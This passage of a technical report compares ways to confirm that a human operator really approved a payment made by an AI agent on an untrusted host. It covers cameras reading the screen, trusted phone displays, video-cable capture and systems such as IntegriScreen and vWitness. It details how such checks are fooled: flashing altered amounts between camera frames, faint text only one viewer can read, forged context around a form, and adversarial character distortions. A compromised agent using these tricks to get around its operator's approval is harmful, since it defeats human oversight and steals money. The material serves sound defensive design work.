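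Attestation also doesn't guarantee that the phone's software gives the key the right thing to sign. In the prototype that Breckenridge and colleagues built, the phone's secure hardware receives confirmation that someone presented a fingerprint or face, but no information about what was on the phone's display at the time. The service therefore also has to verify that the app and operating system are genuine. If the phone used a camera, the image-recognition software would become part of the trusted computing base too, because a phone that misread 250 as 2,500 would produce a valid signature on the wrong amount.

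### A camera that only watches

Neither study considers a camera aimed at the host's screen, so applying the theorem to that setup is this report's own analysis, which compares three arrangements for the bank transfer. In all three, the phone has an attested key that cannot be extracted, and the bank pays only if the phone's signed statement matches the order. Condition (ii) therefore holds, and the outcome depends on condition (i).

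| Arrangement | Link from phone to operator | Link from operator to phone | Does condition (i) hold? | What a valid signature tells the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | None | None | No | The phone read this payment on the screen |
| Camera and button | None | One bit | Only if operator and camera see the same payment | Someone pressed the button while the phone read this payment |
| Phone with its own trusted display | Authentic | One bit, which refers to the display | Yes | The operator approved this payment |

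With only a camera, the phone films the monitor, reads the payment and sends the bank a signed copy of what it read. The phone and the operator have no direct channel, so information about the operator reaches the phone only through the host. The phone can therefore be treated as part of the bank, and the 2015 result rules out authentic communication in this setup.

The closest published case is Sound-Proof, a login system in which a computer and the user's phone both record the background noise. The phone compares the recordings and tells the server whether they match. A match indicates that the phone is near the computer. In *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016) applied the 2015 theorem to Sound-Proof and found that it cannot authenticate a message such as a payment from a compromised computer, even if the user never makes a mistake and the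 designers add the payment to every message in the protocol.

A camera picks up much more than a microphone and can catch some attacks. Suppose the host displays a payment of 250 euros to the account ending in 4417 while sending the bank an order for 2,500 euros to the account ending in 9052. The phone reports the displayed payment to the bank, which notices the mismatch and does not pay. The attacker has to show the fraudulent payment on the screen to get the money.

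With an agent, that may be easy. The attacker waits until the operator has left the room, displays the order for 2,500 euros and submits the same order. The phone reads the screen correctly, the bank finds that the reading matches the order, and the payment goes through without the operator's approval. This is the simulated operator from the impossibility proof, with a screen added. The match shows only that the host displayed the same order it submitted, which an attacker can make it do.

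The operator could close this gap by telling the phone in advance that he wants to pay 250 euros to Jana Novak's account. The phone would then no longer only watch, because it would have received an authentic message naming the payment. It could sign that message at once, and the bank would not need the camera's reading as proof of approval. If the phone instead got the task from the host, the attacker could change it on the way.

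### Adding a button

If the operator has to press a button on the phone before it signs, software on the host can't press it for them. An attacker then needs the operator to be there and to agree to something. The press conveys only a yes, without an amount or an account number.

The 2015 model assumes that a human can send any message over a link, so a diagram of this arrangement might wrongly suggest that it is safe, since it links the operator to the device and the device to the bank. Breckenridge and colleagues distinguish a keypad, on which a person can enter any message, from a confirmation, which carries one bit per request. They rate a confirmation without a trusted display as insecure in both directions, because the attacker can show the human a harmless request while the device signs a different one. Security keys that plug into a computer and have a touch sensor but no screen fail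 condition (i) for this reason, although their hardware is sound and their keys are attested. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which compares approval designs for agents, likewise classes an approval on a separate device as incomplete if it covers a whole session rather than a particular action.

A phone with a camera has one advantage over a security key, which is that it can see the screen the operator is looking at. That screen can supply the details missing from the button press, but only under an extra assumption. Let *v* be the payment that the operator takes in from the screen when he presses the button, and *r* the payment that the phone reads at that moment. The operator approves *v* and the phone signs *r*. Approval-binding requires that he approved whatever the phone signed, which is guaranteed if

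*r* = *v* at every press.

This is the same-view assumption, that the operator and the camera see the same content on the screen. If it holds, the press and the screen together amount to a message from the operator to the phone, "I approve *r*", that the attacker cannot forge. The link from operator to phone then counts as authentic, which satisfies condition (i). If the assumption fails at a single press, the attacker can obtain a valid signature on a payment the operator never saw.

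The assumption does not require the screen to be accurate. If the host shows 250 euros to both the operator and the camera but sends the bank an order for 2,500, the phone signs for 250 and the bank refuses the order because the amounts don't match. If the bank doesn't check the phone's signatures, condition (ii) fails and the fraudulent order goes through as it would without the phone.

An attacker would therefore try to make the two views differ. The host could show 250 euros while the operator reads, switch to 2,500 as his finger comes down, and switch back a fraction of a second later. The phone would then sign the payment for 2,500. This exploits a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, the interval between inspecting something and acting on it. Dhar and colleagues rejected signed screenshots partly because of a similar trick. To prevent it here, the phone could sign only a payment that had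 stayed unchanged on the screen for several seconds before the press.

That rule doesn't prevent the operator and the phone from reading different parts of the screen. A page might show Jana Novak's payment in large type in the middle and the fraudulent one in a corner, and the operator might read the first while the phone reads the second. The operator might also check the amount but skip the account number, or the camera might misread the screen without any trick by the attacker. A designer can make such failures less likely by fixing where the payment must appear and blocking the signature if the phone finds more than one payment, but the operator still sees only what the host displays.

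### A phone that shows the payment itself

The same-view assumption is unnecessary if the phone displays the payment it is about to sign. The operator reads 250 euros and the account number on the phone and presses the button there, and the phone signs exactly what it displayed. This works only if no other software can cover or imitate the phone's display. Breckenridge and colleagues grade a trusted display combined with a one-bit confirmation as an authentic link in each direction, which is enough for condition (i).

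With this arrangement, the bank doesn't have to send the payment details to the phone by a route that avoids the host. Suppose the attacker has submitted the order for 2,500 euros and the bank's request for approval travels through the host. If the attacker forwards the request unchanged, the operator sees 2,500 on the phone and refuses. If the attacker changes it to 250, the operator approves, but the phone's signature covers 250 and doesn't match the order the bank is holding. The attacker can also block the request, but that stops the payment without stealing any money.

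The camera is optional here, but it can carry data. In Cronto, one of the systems in the 2016 study, the computer displays an encrypted picture from the bank, and the phone scans and decrypts it. The phone therefore does not need to interpret the bank's web page.

An operator can approve an action without reading the trusted display, and Breckenridge and colleagues leave this case outside their model. Basin and colleagues addressed it in 2016 by modelling an untrained person who may take any action. A protocol in which the device displays the payment and waits for "OK" fails with such a person, who may press the button without looking. Basin and colleagues then had the device show a fresh code next to the payment and wait for the person to enter it. He has to look at the display to copy the code, but he can still ignore the payment, so this version is secure only for someone who always compares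 the displayed payment with the one he intended.

Of the six phone-based systems in the comparison, only Phoolproof authenticated messages even for an untrained person. Its user enters the message on the phone himself, so he cannot approve a payment that he did not type. For the transfer to Jana Novak, the operator would have to type the amount and the account number into the phone, which is most of the work he wanted the agent to do.

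## Reading a screen with a camera

A phone that read the payment off the monitor would spare the operator that typing. Researchers at MIT were working on such devices in 2002, before most people had a camera in their phone. In *The untrusted computer problem and camera-based authentication*, Clarke, Gassend and colleagues (2002) considered someone who banks on a public computer. She also has a trusted remote computer, called the proxy, but everything she exchanges with it passes through the public machine. In the transfer to Jana Novak, the public machine corresponds to the host, and the bank's own server could act as the proxy.

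A trusted device can help her in two ways. It can decrypt the proxy's messages and show them on its own display. What the host's monitor shows then no longer matters, but she has to read everything on a small display. Or the messages can stay on the large monitor while the device checks that they appear there unaltered. Both MIT devices take this second approach.

They need a camera for this because a data cable from the host would not prove what the monitor shows. Software on the host controls what is sent over a USB cable, so a compromised host could send the device an image of one payment while the monitor showed another. A camera captures light from the monitor itself, so the host has to use the same display for both the camera and the person.

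### Pixel mapping

Azhar, in *Camera Based Authentication Methods*, a student report from Linköping University, describes how the two prototypes worked. One of them rebuilds the screen pixel by pixel. Applied to the transfer, it works as follows:

1. The operator fixes the camera in front of the monitor, and the device works out which of the camera's pixels see which pixels of the screen. This calibration succeeds only if at least one camera pixel sees each screen pixel. The camera must then stay completely still for the rest of the session.
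2. The operator types the payment into the host, which forwards it to the proxy.
3. The proxy sends back a picture of the order it received, for the host to display. A strip at the bottom of the screen carries an encrypted nonce (a number used only once), an encrypted one-time password and a message authentication code. The proxy computes this code from the content and a key that it shares with the device, so the host cannot forge it.
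4. The device photographs the screen, rebuilds the picture with the help of the map and computes the code again. The nonce prevents the host from replaying a picture from an earlier session.
5. If everything matches, the device decrypts the one-time password and displays it.
6. The operator reads the order on the monitor. If it is correct, he types the password into the host, which passes it on to the proxy as his approval.

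The order is unprotected on its way to the proxy in step 2, so a compromised host can change 250 euros to 2,500. The host must then either show the operator the wrong amount or alter the proxy's picture, which invalidates the code. An agent on the host can't approve the payment by itself, because the password is readable only on the device.

An authentication code check fails if the device misreads even one pixel. The 1512 by 982 screen from the earlier example has about 1.48 million pixels. If the device misread one pixel in a million, at random, it would rebuild the whole picture correctly only about 23 percent of the time. A designer can use fewer, more distinct colours to reduce misreadings. The designer can also let the device correct small errors, but it will then overlook small alterations too.

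### Character recognition on the proxy

The other prototype reads text instead of pixels. It was the subject of a master's thesis by Kotwal (2002), *The untrusted computer problem and camera based authentication using optical character recognition*. The device has an infrared link to the host, through which it can reach the proxy and leave the demanding computation to it. In Azhar's account, the steps are these:

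1. The proxy sends a message, which the host displays.
2. The device photographs the screen. It sends the photograph to the proxy through the host, together with an encrypted nonce and an authentication code that prevents the host from substituting another photograph.
3. The proxy checks the nonce and the code, runs character recognition on the photograph and compares the result with the message it sent.
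4. If they agree, the proxy returns an authenticated "yes". The device checks this reply and shows a green light.
5. To approve what is on the screen, the operator gives a command on the device. The device takes a photograph and sends it to the proxy with the word "accept", again with a nonce and a code. The proxy checks this photograph in the same way before it acts.

The photograph in step 5 ties the approval to what the screen shows when the operator accepts. Without it, the host could wait for the green light and then change the text.

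This version needs no calibration, and the camera can move, but it needs a better camera and more computing power. Azhar warns that a distorted photograph can make the proxy reject a genuine screen. Both devices were still in development when Clarke and colleagues described them. Phones now have enough computing power to recognise text themselves, so they don't have to send photographs through the host.

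### What the person sees and what the camera sees

Character recognition software doesn't fail on the same text as people do, a problem that exact pixel matching largely avoids. If the operator can read grey lettering on a slightly different grey background but the camera can't, the host can show him text that the device never checks. It could display the genuine order for 2,500 euros and add a grey note that this is only a sample and that his own order will follow once he accepts.

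An attacker can equally well exploit lettering that the camera can read and the operator can't. The host can display the 2,500-euro order in faint grey for the device and draw "250 euros" beside it in an ornamental style that the device's software mistakes for decoration. The device then confirms the 2,500-euro order, and the operator believes it has confirmed an order for 250 euros.

Anything that only the person or only the camera can read breaks the same-view assumption and leaves room for deception. Pixel mapping reduces this risk because it checks decoration as well as text, but it can't eliminate it. Camera readings vary a little, so a practical device has to accept small differences in brightness. If it accepts differences of up to ten steps on the usual 256-level scale, the host can write in a shade eight steps from the background, which the operator may be able to read.

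In *Securing Interactive Sessions Using Mobile Device through Visual Channel and Visual Inspection*, Fang and Chang (2010) tried to link the two views. They noted that many cameras could not capture a whole screen precisely enough. Their 640 by 480 pixel test webcam captured about 400 by 300 screen pixels at a time, or 8 percent of a 1512 by 982 screen. Their server therefore displays sensitive data as a series of barcodes, and the user holds the phone over the ones he wants to read.

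This allows what they call a rearrangement attack, in which the host shows genuine barcodes in the wrong order, so that an amount might appear beside the wrong account. As a defence, they made each barcode look like a number when seen as a whole. The user checks that the numbers are in order, while the phone reads the data.

The host must not be able to repaint a number without damaging the data underneath. Each point of the number therefore consists of three pixels in an L shape, which also carry two bits of data. Of the eight possible patterns, four look mostly white and four mostly black. A secret key determines which data each pattern stands for, and there are 4! × 4! = 576 possible assignments. A host without the key that changes a point from black to white has a one in four chance of leaving the data intact. To turn one digit into another, it must change at least 14 points, and the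 phone refuses to decode data with more than three errors. Fang and Chang give the attacker's chance of success as less than 3.98 percent, but the formula they use,

Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(14, k) × 0.75ᵏ × 0.25¹⁴⁻ᵏ,

comes to about 0.004 percent, a thousand times smaller.

The method protects only content that the server has turned into barcodes, so it doesn't work when a phone has to read an ordinary bank page.

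### Changes between frames

A camera can also miss something because it appears between two frames. Suppose the device reads *f* frames a second and some content is visible for *d* seconds. Frames arrive 1/*f* seconds apart, so if the content appears at a random moment, the probability that at least one frame catches it is

P = min(1, *f* · *d*).

*IntegriScreen* (Sluganovic, Ulqinaku and colleagues, 2020) measured reading speeds on three phones that watched a web form. The software was fast because it read only known locations on the form. When it tried to read all the text on a large part of the screen, it processed less than one frame every two seconds. Fang and Chang reported about five frames a second for decoding barcodes on phones from 2010. The table applies the formula to these speeds and to ProtectIOn, the box described earlier that intercepts the video cable.

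| Device and task | Frames read per second | Chance of catching content visible for 100 ms | Shortest display it always catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone reading all text on a large area | Under 0.5 | Under 5% | Over 2 seconds |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 reading a known form | 2.6 | 26% | 385 ms |
| Google Pixel 2 XL reading a known form | 3.3 | 33% | 303 ms |
| Samsung Galaxy S9+ reading a known form | 4.7 | 47% | 213 ms |
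| Phones from 2010 decoding barcodes | About 5 | About 50% | About 200 ms |
| ProtectIOn on the video cable | 25 | 100% | 40 ms |

Content that stays on the screen is not affected. If a wrong account number remains visible for several seconds, even the slower phones have time to read it.

Brief changes matter most when software does the typing. A compromised agent program could put 2,500 in the amount field, submit the form and restore 250 within a tenth of a second. The operator would probably notice at most a flicker, and the fastest of the three phones would miss the change more than half the time.

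A faster camera can make an attack more likely to succeed if the phone signs whatever it read in its latest frame. The host can flash a payment of 2,500 euros for 100 milliseconds, and the phone reads it 26 percent of the time on the slowest phone and 47 percent on the fastest. The rule suggested earlier, that a payment must stay unchanged for several seconds before the phone signs it, prevents this attack because reading the flashed payment only restarts the wait.

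A device can also film a screen faster than it can read the text on it. Even the cheap webcam that Fang and Chang used could film up to 30 frames a second. A device could compare each frame with the one before, which takes little computing power, and run character recognition only when something has changed. At 30 frames a second, it would capture at least one frame of any change that lasted at least 34 milliseconds, although it might not be able to read that frame.

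At still shorter intervals, the camera can pick up signals that are invisible to people. Take a monitor that redraws its picture 120 times a second. The host can draw lettering slightly lighter than the background in one redraw and equally darker in the next. If the background has brightness *g* and the difference is *a*, the operator's eye blends the two into

((*g* + *a*) + (*g* − *a*)) / 2 = *g*

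and he sees only the background. A camera with an exposure of a thousandth of a second captures one of the two versions, with the lettering in it. This is the grey-on-grey problem again, with time in place of contrast. An exposure of a sixtieth of a second covers two full redraws, so the camera blends them as the eye does.

Most phone cameras also record each frame line by line. If the host changes the picture partway through a frame, one photograph can combine the top of one screen with the bottom of the next. For example, it could show Jana Novak's name from one payment and the amount from another. Comparing several frames would expose this.

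### Angle, glare and resolution

Reading text from photographs of screens has become much more reliable. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests software on 1,355 document pages, each captured under five conditions: scanned from a printed copy, photographed from a bent print, photographed in bad light, photographed at an angle, and photographed on a display. The displays were of five kinds, from an office monitor to a phone. Because every condition uses the same pages, a lower score reflects the conditions and not harder text. The score, out of 100, averages accuracy on text, tables and formulas. The highest published results come from a small model described in *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026).

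| Software | Scanned | Photographed from a screen | Uneven light | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-StructureV3 | 84.68 | 66.89 | 73.38 | 37.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.43 | 76.75 | 80.88 | 75.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.47 | 88.86 | 89.53 | 89.45 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.74 | 92.78 | 93.28 | 92.66 |
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | 96.41 | 94.47 | 95.39 | 94.46 |

PP-StructureV3, an older type of system that analyses the layout in separate steps, loses more than half its score when the page is tilted. The best recent models lose about two points under any of these conditions. On text alone, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 has an error rate of 4.5 percent on photographed screens and 3.6 percent on scans, so most of its errors are not caused by the screen.

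Photographs of screens have a particular defect, wavy bands called moiré, which appear when the display's pixel grid interferes with the grid on the camera's sensor. According to *Character-interested binary-like image learning for text image demoiréing*, these bands make it harder for software to find and recognise characters. Cui and colleagues found that older systems often mistake reflections for layout boundaries and then read the text in the wrong order.

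Accuracy still drops in harsher conditions. *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) presents Wild-OmniDocBench, a test that combines photographs of creased and folded paper with photographs of monitors and phones that show moiré and reflections. Xiaomi-OCR-0 scores 87.94 on it, compared with 96.83 on a clean set of similar documents, and its text error rate rises from 3.1 to 12.3 percent. An unknown part of that loss comes from the creased paper rather than the screens.

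None of these figures measures the error rate for a payment form. The test pages include academic papers, magazines and financial reports, which are harder to read than a few large words in known positions. IntegriScreen, reading simple forms on a 2018 phone, verified 98 percent of them from straight ahead and 93 percent from an angle. But a single wrong digit barely affects a document's score and can send a payment to the wrong account. The document tests also had no attacker, whereas a compromised host can choose the fonts, colours and positions that the software reads worst.

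The phone's position affects how well it can read the screen. Text viewed from an angle θ to one side appears cos θ times as wide, which is half its full width at 60 degrees and about a quarter at 75. *Evaluating OCR Performance for Assistive Technology* (2026) tested four recognition programs on signs at angles up to 75 degrees and found that accuracy fell as the angle widened. A phone directly in front of the monitor gets the best view but blocks the operator's. Smart glasses would avoid blocking it because their camera faces roughly where the wearer does. DXOMARK's *AI-Powered SmartGlasses* describes a test of such glasses that includes reading text on a laptop.

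Camera resolution limits pixel mapping more than character recognition. A 3840 by 2160 monitor has 8.3 million pixels. A camera filming at the same resolution would have one pixel for each only if the screen filled the frame exactly, since any margin would leave some screen pixels without a camera pixel of their own. The same camera could easily read ordinary text, because character recognition needs only enough detail to tell a 3 from an 8. Small print that the operator can read by leaning forward may still be too small for the camera, so the host could also use small print to show text that the device won't check.

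### Reading the video cable instead

A capture box on the cable between the host and the monitor avoids most of these problems. It receives the colour of every pixel as a number, so angle, glare and moiré do not affect it, and it needs no calibration. The authentication code from the 2002 design would work without any allowance for error, provided the box captured the signal without compression. A box that keeps up with the monitor would also catch every brief change. ProtectIOn's prototype ran at 25 frames a second, which was too slow to do this.

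The video cable carries the signal that the monitor turns into a picture, unlike a USB cable that carries screenshots. Software on the host can't send the box one picture and the monitor another, as long as the box is connected between the host and the monitor and the monitor has no other source.

The box does not check what happens after the signal leaves it. A monitor with altered internal software could display something different, so ProtectIOn has to assume that the monitor is uncompromised. Many monitors also have several inputs and accept commands from the computer over the video cable to switch between them. A compromised host connected by a second cable could switch the monitor to that input while the box kept receiving the correct form. To prevent this, the box would have to block such commands, and the operator would have to make sure that nothing else was plugged into the monitor.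 A camera would reveal the switch because it films the picture on the screen.

Exact pixels also let a box read more text that a person can't see, such as grey letters that differ from their background by a single step. If the box extracted all the text it found, the host could show it an entire payment order that was invisible to the operator. The box therefore has to disregard or flag lettering that is too faint, too small or too brief for a person to read, and its designer has to set those limits.

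The box is also of little use on a laptop's built-in screen, because the cable runs inside the case. If the operator connects an external monitor through the box, the host can show one payment on that monitor and another on the laptop's own screen, so the box may verify a picture that the operator isn't looking at.

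## Comparing the screen with what the server receives

Reading the screen correctly protects the operator only if the reading is compared with the order the bank received. IntegriScreen, the 2020 system whose reading speeds appear above, makes this comparison at the server. In this method, which Sluganovic and colleagues call visual supervision, a phone's camera reads the screen continuously while someone fills in a web form, and the server accepts the form only if the phone's reading agrees with what the computer submits. IntegriScreen is the closest published precedent for a phone that checks an agent's screen, though it was built for a person at the keyboard.

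The design assumes the attacker controls the network as well as the host. It is not meant to keep the data secret or prevent an attacker from blocking the form.

### One form from start to finish

Suppose the operator fills in the transfer to Jana Novak himself, with a phone on a stand facing the monitor. IntegriScreen would handle it as follows:

1. The host displays the bank's form, which has a solid green border. The phone finds the border's four corners in the camera image and uses them to correct the perspective, as if the camera faced the screen squarely.
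2. The phone reads the form's title in the upper left corner and fetches the matching layout specification from the bank. The specification lists every label and field, with its position inside the border and its initial text.
3. The phone compares the screen with the specification and tells the operator to start once everything matches. It repeats the comparison on every frame it processes, and also looks for text in places that should be empty.
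4. The operator types the amount and the account number. The phone records the latest value of each field.
5. The operator presses "Submit" on the computer and then on the phone. The host sends the bank its order, and the phone sends its own reading over a separate encrypted connection.
6. The bank compares the two and accepts the order if they match. If the host has sent an order for 2,500 euros to the account ending in 9052, they don't match, and the phone shows the operator both versions so that he can confirm the right one.

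The layout specification is needed because comparing values wouldn't reveal that the host had swapped two labels or changed the currency. The operator would type the wrong values himself, and the phone and the host would both pass them on unchanged. The host could also display a false title to make the phone fetch an attacker's specification. But the phone sends its reading to the same address that supplied the specification, so the bank would never receive a matching reading and would refuse the order.

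### Rules for typing

The specification can't predict what the operator will type, so the phone protects the typed values with three rules.

Only the field in focus, which the form marks with a blue rectangle, may change. Without this rule, the host could rewrite the account number while the operator was looking at the amount.

The operator's hands must also be visible and moving when a value changes. Otherwise the host could edit the form one field at a time after the operator left the desk. The prototype checks for movement in the lower part of the camera image, in front of the keyboard. An agent has no hands, so it could not satisfy this rule.

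Finally, after a value changes, the focus must stay on that field for at least 300 milliseconds after the last edit and at least 2 seconds in total. This stops the host from jumping to the account number, changing it and jumping back before the operator notices. The 300 milliseconds give the camera time to read the new value. If a phone takes longer than that, it may read the last digit only after the focus has moved on, which would cause a false alarm but would not let an attack through.

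Sluganovic and colleagues write that the time limits don't restrict normal use. At the typing speed they simulated, 120 to 200 milliseconds per character, "250" takes about half a second to type, so the operator would have to wait another second and a half before moving to the next field.

The rules let the operator check one field at a time, because the phone monitors each value after he leaves the field. This makes the same-view assumption more plausible than if he had to reread the whole form before pressing the button. However, the host can still alter the field he is typing in. The camera can't distinguish such a change from his own typing, so the design relies on him to notice it.

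### Test results

The first test used 100 randomly generated forms with no attack. Each form had four to nine elements and stayed on the screen for five seconds. The Samsung Galaxy S9+ verified 98 percent of the forms, the Google Pixel 2 XL 93 percent and the Samsung Galaxy S6 82 percent.

In the next test, one program imitated a typist while another replaced three consecutive characters somewhere on the form. The phone caught 91 of 92 changes made during typing to a field other than the one being typed in, and all 100 changes made while the form was loading. A system that missed 3 percent of attacks would still catch 100 in a row about one time in twenty. The simulated attacks were also crude, with random timing and characters, and did not target weaknesses in the text recognition. For example, the prototype ignores differences in spacing and capitalisation, so it would accept "MW" (megawatts)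 in place of "mW" (milliwatts), although a specification could require a stricter match.

Sluganovic and colleagues then asked 15 people aged 21 to 31 to fill in ten bank transfers each, while the computer carried out four kinds of attack. The paper gives some of the results as percentages, and the counts in the last three rows are calculated from those.

| Attack | Who has to notice it | Attacks stopped |
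|---|---|---|
| Change the account number while the participant is typing it | Participant | 12 of 15 |
| Move the focus to another field, change it and move back | Participant | 14 of 15 |
| Change a field that is not in focus | Phone, which warns the participant | 15 of 15 |
| Change a field after three seconds without typing | Phone, which warns the participant | 10 of 11 |

Participants stopped 51 of the 56 attacks, or 91 percent. The most important result is in the first row, where the phone couldn't help and three of the 15 participants submitted an altered account number.

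Fifteen people are too few to establish how often this would happen. With 12 detections out of 15, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 52 to 96 percent. The total of 56 attacks is less informative than 56 independent trials would be, because it combines different attacks on the same 15 people.

The participants were also young, used test data and took part only once. Nobody warned them of simulated attacks, but their instructions explained that the app protected against malware that modifies transactions, so they may have watched the screen more closely than someone paying a bill. On the other hand, each attack changed only three characters. A thief needs the number of an account he controls, which would usually differ from Jana Novak's in more places and be easier to spot, although he could change the amount by adding just one zero.

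Some participants mistook the attacks for technical glitches. If an operator did the same, the attacker could try again on the next transfer. At a detection rate of 80 percent, an attacker who targeted five transfers would have about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once.

### False alarms

Even a small error rate adds up when every element on a form has to match. The Galaxy S9+ read 99.75 percent of elements correctly. If errors are independent, the chance that it reads all the elements on an eight-element form is

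0.9975⁸ ≈ 0.98,

so about 2 percent of forms would fail without any attack. That is about 10 forms in 500. The table repeats the calculation for the other setups and compares it with the measured results.

| Phone and position | Elements read correctly | Forms expected to pass | Forms that passed | Failures per 500 forms, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S9+, facing the screen | 99.75% | 98% | 98% | 10 |
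| Galaxy S9+, to one side | 99.12% | 93% | 93% | 35 |
| Pixel 2 XL, facing the screen | 97.86% | 84% | 93% | 35 |
| Galaxy S6, facing the screen | 95.15% | 67% | 82% | 90 |

The two older phones did better than the formula predicts, probably because their errors clustered on a few difficult forms.

A false alarm delays the transfer but loses no money. In the user study, three participants had to reload a form because the phone had misread it, and the server never reported a false mismatch. The greater danger is that people stop taking alarms seriously. If an attacker interferes with one transfer in 10,000, the best phone would raise about 200 false alarms over those 10,000 transfers and at most one real one. Participants in the study were told to correct the values and carry on if they believed the phone had misread the screen. An operator who has done this 200 times may well do it again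 when the alarm is real.

Text recognition has improved since 2020, so a new version would presumably raise fewer false alarms. To limit false alarms to one in every 500 forms, it would have to read 99.975 percent of elements correctly.

### Checks that run on the host

A hypervisor, which runs beneath the operating system, can also check what happens on the screen. It has access to the exact pixels and real key presses. Several research systems use a hypervisor as their trusted component, as IntegriScreen uses the phone.

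The simplest of these systems, *Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009), tries to distinguish messages sent by people from those sent by hijacked computers by timing alone. Before sending an email or a web request, a program requests a signature from a small trusted component. In the basic version, the component signs only if someone has used the keyboard or mouse within the last second. A security chip releases the signing key only to unmodified code. Using activity records from 328 people at Intel, the paper estimates that the system would remove more than 92 percent of the spam that got past an existing filter, without blocking any legitimate email.

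Gummadi and colleagues acknowledge that malicious software can "harvest" real activity by waiting for a key press and then requesting a signature for its own message. They therefore allow only one signature per second, which severely limits a spammer who wants to send tens of thousands of messages in a few hours. This limit would not stop a thief who needs only one payment, because malware could obtain a signature for an order of 2,500 euros while the operator was typing a letter. Gummadi and colleagues considered comparing the keystrokes with the content of the message, but dropped the idea because people constantly switch windows, delete text and overwrite it.

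Jang, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Gyrus*, avoided this problem by using the text on the screen instead of the keystrokes. Their system runs everyday applications in a virtual machine and keeps its trusted software outside. For a payment, it works as follows:

1. A helper program inside the virtual machine extracts the text from the form's text boxes, using functions that Windows provides for screen readers. Gyrus does not trust this program.
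2. The trusted software draws its own text boxes exactly over the originals and fills them with the extracted text. The operator sees only these copies.
3. If malware makes the helper report 2,500 instead of 250, the operator sees 2,500 and corrects it.
4. When the operator clicks the button that sends the payment, the trusted software records the text in its boxes.
5. A filter on the network connection lets the request through only if its contents match that record.

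Gyrus blocked every attack in the tests, including scripts that submitted malicious content on PayPal pages. Because it filters requests as they leave the computer, it doesn't need the bank's cooperation. But an attacker who steals the operator's login can send a payment from another computer, where there is no filter. Someone also has to write a description of each application's buttons, text boxes and network requests, which is impractical if the application encodes its text in a complicated way.

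Step 3 depends on the operator noticing a wrong value as he types. IntegriScreen makes the same assumption, and 3 of its 15 participants failed to notice.

### Context forgery

Gyrus protects the text boxes, but the host still draws the labels, buttons and instructions around them. Shuang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Inputs and Context to Verify User Intentions in Internet Services*, point out that an attacker could swap the "OK" and "Cancel" buttons. The operator would click what looked like "Cancel", and Gyrus would register a genuine click on "OK" along with text the operator had really typed. They call this context forgery: a person gives genuine input in response to a false display. The hidden-zero trick described earlier, in which the user types 100 but sees 10, is another example.

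Shuang, Wong and Lie (2020), in *Using Context and Interactions to Verify User-Intended Network Requests*, distinguish four variants:

- The attacker changes a small part of the page, such as a label.
- The attacker leaves a protected form intact and replaces everything around it.
- The attacker falsifies something the host itself draws, such as the mouse pointer or the typed digits.
- The attacker exploits the delay between seeing and acting, for example by showing a series of fake confirmation windows until the user clicks "Yes" out of habit on the real one.

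They illustrate the second variant with a page that asks for a charitable donation above a genuine payment form. The victim fills in the form, and the money goes to the attacker. They argue that this attack defeats systems that protect only part of the screen, including ProtectIOn. ProtectIOn dims the rest of the screen only when the pointer reaches the form, and by then the victim may have read the false request.

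IntegriScreen appears to have the same weakness, because it examines only what is inside the green border. The host could display a notice above the border saying that Jana Novak's account number has changed to one ending in 9052. The operator would type the new number, and the phone would read the same number that the bank received, so every check would succeed. The IntegriScreen tests included no attacks of this kind.

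A system that checks the whole page could catch the false notice, but it would also encounter more harmless differences, because browsers, fonts and display settings slightly change how a page looks from one computer to another. Shuang and colleagues built a system called VInt that compares text by character recognition and pictures by their colour and position. In a test on 833 pairs of page images, VInt detected all 686 pairs that differed in meaning but also flagged 15 of the 147 that did not. Its accuracy was 98.2 percent and its false alarm rate was about 10 percent. The false alarm rate matters more in normal use, where nearly every page is harmless. The errors came from foreign-language text, mixed font sizes and text inside pictures, which a bank could avoid on its own forms.

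### How vWitness separates tampering from harmless differences

*vWitness* (Shuang, Zhao and Lie, 2023) replaced these fixed rules with neural networks. The bank supplies a picture of the whole page and a list of its elements, with the position and expected content of each. The browser shows the page in full-screen mode, so there is no room around it for a false notice. Trusted software beneath the operating system copies the screen image at random intervals of up to half a second.

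For each character, one network takes a 32-by-32-pixel image and the expected character, and outputs whether they match. This is easier than ordinary character recognition because the network doesn't have to identify the character. A second network compares pictures on the page with their expected appearance in the same way.

To train the text network, Shuang and colleagues rendered 94 characters in 231 fonts, using three browser engines on Windows and macOS. They then shifted, enlarged and slightly corrupted the images, which gave them 278,256 examples. They paired each image once with the correct character and once with a wrong one. This way, the network could learn to ignore differences in how a computer smooths the edges of a 1 but reject a stroke that turns it into a 7.

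The system also checks what the operator types. An untrusted browser extension reports the values, and the text network confirms that they appear on the screen. The system accepts a change only if it is in the field in focus and the real keyboard or mouse is active at the time. When the operator submits the form, the trusted software compares the values with the outgoing request and signs the request if they match.

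The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 99.97 percent, but the tests on whole pages were small. vWitness accepted all 100 harmless forms and detected 39 of 40 tampered screens. The tampered screens came from Android apps, and vWitness treated each as a single picture. In the one it missed, the attacker had altered text inside an image. The text network detected this change when the researchers ran that network separately.

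vWitness accepted all 100 harmless forms, but this doesn't prove that it raises fewer false alarms than IntegriScreen on its best phone. A system that wrongly rejected 2 percent of harmless forms would still accept 100 in a row about 13 percent of the time. But each form required 464 character checks on average, so the text network could make only about one error in 23,000 checks to keep failures down to 2 percent of forms. In this test, it made about 46,000 checks without a false alarm.

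Neural networks are also vulnerable to deliberate distortions. The most robust version of the text network, which was limited to a single font and applied a strict threshold, judged 69 percent of distorted characters correctly on average. With the largest distortions, the strongest attack fooled it more than 98 percent of the time. Shuang and colleagues argue that people would notice such distortions and that an attacker would usually have to alter several characters. For a payment, however, altering one digit may be enough, such as changing 250 to 950.

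The random timing prevents an attacker from restoring the correct page just before each check. The attacker can still show something false between two checks, which the paper treats as harmless because people may not perceive an image shown for less than half a second. The 2020 paper cites a weaker finding, that people can recall only half of what they see in that time, and half of a short payment form could include the amount.

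### Trusting the hypervisor or the phone

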